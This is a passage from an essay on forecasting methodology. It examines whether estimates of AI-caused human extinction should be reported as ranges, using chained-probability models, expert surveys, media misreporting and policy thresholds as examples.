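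But multiplying the probabilities magnifies small uncertainties. The upper end for each step is only twice the lower end, yet the upper end for extinction is 64 times the lower. If the forecaster splits one step in two and gives both parts the same 40% to 80%, the range falls to between 0.16% and 21% without any new evidence. A careful forecaster would raise the probabilities of the two parts to compensate, but this is easy to forget.

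The ranges for the steps also need support. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a four-step model and reports no known expert estimates for any of the four probabilities. Dividing the question into steps makes an estimate easier to discuss but doesn't necessarily add evidence for it.

The list of steps may also be incomplete. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in which humanity has four protections: AI might never become extremely powerful, people might ban the research, the AI might have harmless goals, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. If each protection has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability that AI destroys humanity is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

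A fifth protection could stand for everything nobody has thought of. If it also has a 50% chance of failing, the probability drops to about 3.1%. If it is actually four separate protections, each with a 50% chance of failing, the probability drops to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for either a number or a range, and that we can only give a probability that depends on what we assume about the unknown protections.

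This overstates the upper end. Unknown protections can't have more than a 100% chance of failing, so they can't raise the probability above 6.25%. If their chance of failing ranges from 0 to 1, the probability of destruction ranges from 0 to 6.25%. The more serious problem is the four 50% figures, which Grossi chose to represent having no opinion about each protection. If those also become ranges of 0 to 1, the result is again 0 to 1.

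Another commentary on the same model, *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), warns that overlooking ways to survive may make the estimate too high. The six-step calculation has the opposite weakness, because it follows only one path to extinction and any omitted path would add to the total.

### Ranges from a distribution over probabilities

The third method is to say how likely each possible probability is to be correct. Good's bell curve for the logarithm of the odds was an early version. Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student studying how to estimate these risks, said he leaned towards this approach in a comment on *p(doom)*, a 2023 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. "P(doom)" is a half-joking name for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction.

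Such a distribution can show how unsure a forecaster is and how much the estimate might change with further research. But the uncertainty disappears when somebody calculates an expected value from it. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, the expected number of deaths is the same as for a probability of exactly 3.7%. A government that maximises expected value would therefore make the same choice in both cases, unless it could wait for more information.

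The average also depends mostly on the highest figures. Changing the 0.1% to one in a million leaves the average at about 3.7%, but changing the 10% to 30% raises it to about 10.4%. A sceptic could therefore show that the lowest figures should be much lower and hardly affect the decision.

A distribution also needs more support than a range. Someone who gives a distribution must judge, for instance, whether 1% is as likely to be right as 10%, whereas someone who gives a credal set containing both need not.

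### What a range does to each objection

If a forecaster avoided these faults as far as possible and reported an honest personal range for extinction by AI, critics would judge it differently depending on which of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections mattered most to them.

A range can show that a reference class is missing, but it can't supply one. If several classes were relevant and gave different frequencies, a range could cover them all, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of the proposed classes is relevant enough. Someone who accepts this and has no other evidence seems to be left with a range of 0 to 1, the same range Walley gives for drawing a red marble before any have been drawn. That range would accurately reflect the lack of evidence, but it wouldn't help a government decide what to do.

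The same is true of the lack of a theory. Suppose a model puts the risk at 1% to 3%, but you think there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the probability could be anything from 0% to 100%. The lower end of your range is then 0.9 × 1%, or 0.9%, and the upper end is 0.9 × 3% + 10%, or 12.7%, most of which is the allowance for error. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, you can't use a model to calculate how likely it is that the model is wrong, so the 10% would be a guess.

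Ranges better answer the charge of false precision. A range such as "0.1% to 10%" doesn't suggest that somebody has measured the risk, and it prepares readers for estimates that differ by orders of magnitude. But it can hide how experts disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two polarised camps of AI experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. A range that covers both camps' estimates includes many middle figures that few people in either camp may believe.

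A range also leaves out the reasons experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. A government would learn more from that finding than from the lowest and highest numbers, because it suggests the experts might disagree less if they discussed the same arguments.

Ranges strengthen the objection about measuring skill. Single probabilities for rare events are already hard to test, and no numerical score rewards every honest range. A range lets the cautious forecaster G avoid an overestimate by saying "0 to 1%" instead of exactly 1%. But someone who reports 0 to 1% for every rare event will almost never look wrong, so we still won't know whether to trust their estimate for AI.

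Ranges could reduce one incentive to report high numbers. A forecaster torn between 0.1%, 1% and 10% would not have to average them into 3.7%. But the other pressures would remain and could raise the upper end of the range instead. Someone who wants to show commitment to AI safety could report "1% to 60%" and would face no scoring penalty for raising the 60%.

The demand for a public justification is the hardest to satisfy, because a range gives the government two figures to explain instead of one. A range can still make the task easier if the policy would be worthwhile at every probability in it. In the policy case described earlier, halving the risk was worth its cost once the risk reached 2%, so the government would only have to defend the claim that the probability is above 2%. It would still have to answer the many superforecasters who put the probability of extinction by AI below 1%.

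Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about policies that rest on tiny probabilities of enormous losses. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a very small chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction is bad enough, a probability of 1% can seem to justify stopping AI development. A range may make this problem worse, because a government that applied the worst-case rule to the AI experts' quartiles would base its policy on 12%, four times their median.

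### Who chooses the ends

Each method gives somebody control over the ends of the range. Whoever reports a survey decides whether to give the quartiles or the extremes. In the AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 25%, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes individual researchers' estimates as ranging from effectively zero to near certainty. The person who chooses the steps in a chain, or sets the weights in a distribution, also has a large influence on the result.

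Readers might then quote only one end of the range, since people who want to restrict AI have an obvious reason to prefer the upper end and their opponents the lower. Nobody seems to have tested this with extinction estimates, but news reports show how easily qualifications disappear. Hubinger's "greater than 10%" gave only a lower limit. The Los Angeles Times headline *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) turned it into a single number, and the article's summary changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which would leave less than half the time.

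The trade magazine IDM did something similar with the 2022 tournament. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* put the tournament's figure for extinction by AI "near 3 per cent", which was the AI experts' median. The passage left out the superforecasters' 0.38%. These examples suggest that some readers will reduce a range to one number whatever the forecaster intends, although they don't show that readers will usually choose the highest.

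Even a number that is reported accurately can mean different things to different people. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself optimistic about technology because her probability of doom was only 15%. They would not call a probability optimistic if it were above roughly one-thousandth of hers.

The same headline figure can also refer to different risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. A range can't correct a misunderstanding about the event. The forecaster has to state the event, the period and any conditions alongside the numbers.

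### The defence of numbers

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words are worse than numbers. When 23 NATO officers said what probabilities they associated with common phrases, their answers varied widely. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the researcher Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI very soon. One reader could take "meaningful risk" to mean 1% and another 40%.

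Hickman also values numbers because they show how people change their minds. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Over the same weeks, US President Joe Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", while Al Jazeera published an article whose title ruled one out. This is a good argument for numerical forecasts of wars, but a weaker one for forecasts of extinction by AI, where Narayanan and Kapoor think that little of the incoming evidence should change anyone's mind.

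Hickman disagrees about the evidence. She thinks new benchmark results, new laws or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan should affect people's estimates, and she suggests paying more attention to forecasters who have been right about AI progress. The tournament results weaken that suggestion, because forecasters' short-run accuracy wasn't linked to any particular view of extinction. Her point about communication is stronger, and it applies to ranges too, since "1% to 10%" is much clearer than "meaningful risk".

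One of her examples shows another advantage of numbers besides the one she intended. She imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at about one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happens, the person raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are incoherent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it already gives one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If the person had said "very unlikely" and then "a bit more worrying", nobody could have found the mistake. Ranges also allow this check if they are narrow enough to conflict.

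Marcus replies differently in *p(doom)*, where he thinks any interval for a catastrophe caused by synthetic biology would have to be broad. He doesn't see this as a reason to neglect precautions, because a risk that can't be estimated isn't necessarily small. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly defends subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities, even though nobody can know an objective probability of doom.

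### Policies that suit a range

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk. Hickman asks what range they have in mind and how much restrictions would increase the risk.

These are fair questions. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The rule that people who want restrictions must justify them gives governments a reason not to restrict AI without good evidence, but it isn't evidence that restrictions would raise the risk.

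Narayanan and Kapoor could answer Hickman's first question without naming an upper limit. Suppose the policy that halved the risk for 10 units also brought 10 units of other benefits, such as better protection against ordinary cyberattacks. At any probability of extinction above zero, the policy would then be better than doing nothing, and the government could adopt it without deciding whose estimate was right.

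That would not settle whether to do more. The policy case included a more expensive option that cut the risk by 90% for 60 units. If the cheaper policy is already worth its cost, the expensive one is better only if the probability of extinction is above 15%. Someone whose range is 0.1% to 12% can rule it out, but someone whose range goes up to 20% can't. The same reader asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high, and the upper end of the range matters a great deal for that question.

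Englander proposes first asking at what probabilities a decision would change, and then checking whether the plausible estimates fall on both sides of any such threshold. If a government would do the same thing at every probability from 10% to 90%, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, it doesn't need to argue about the exact figure.

In the policy case, the first threshold is 2%. The superforecasters' upper quartile of 1% is below it and the AI experts' median of 3% is above it, so a government that trusted both groups would still have to ask what evidence could show whether the risk is above 2%.
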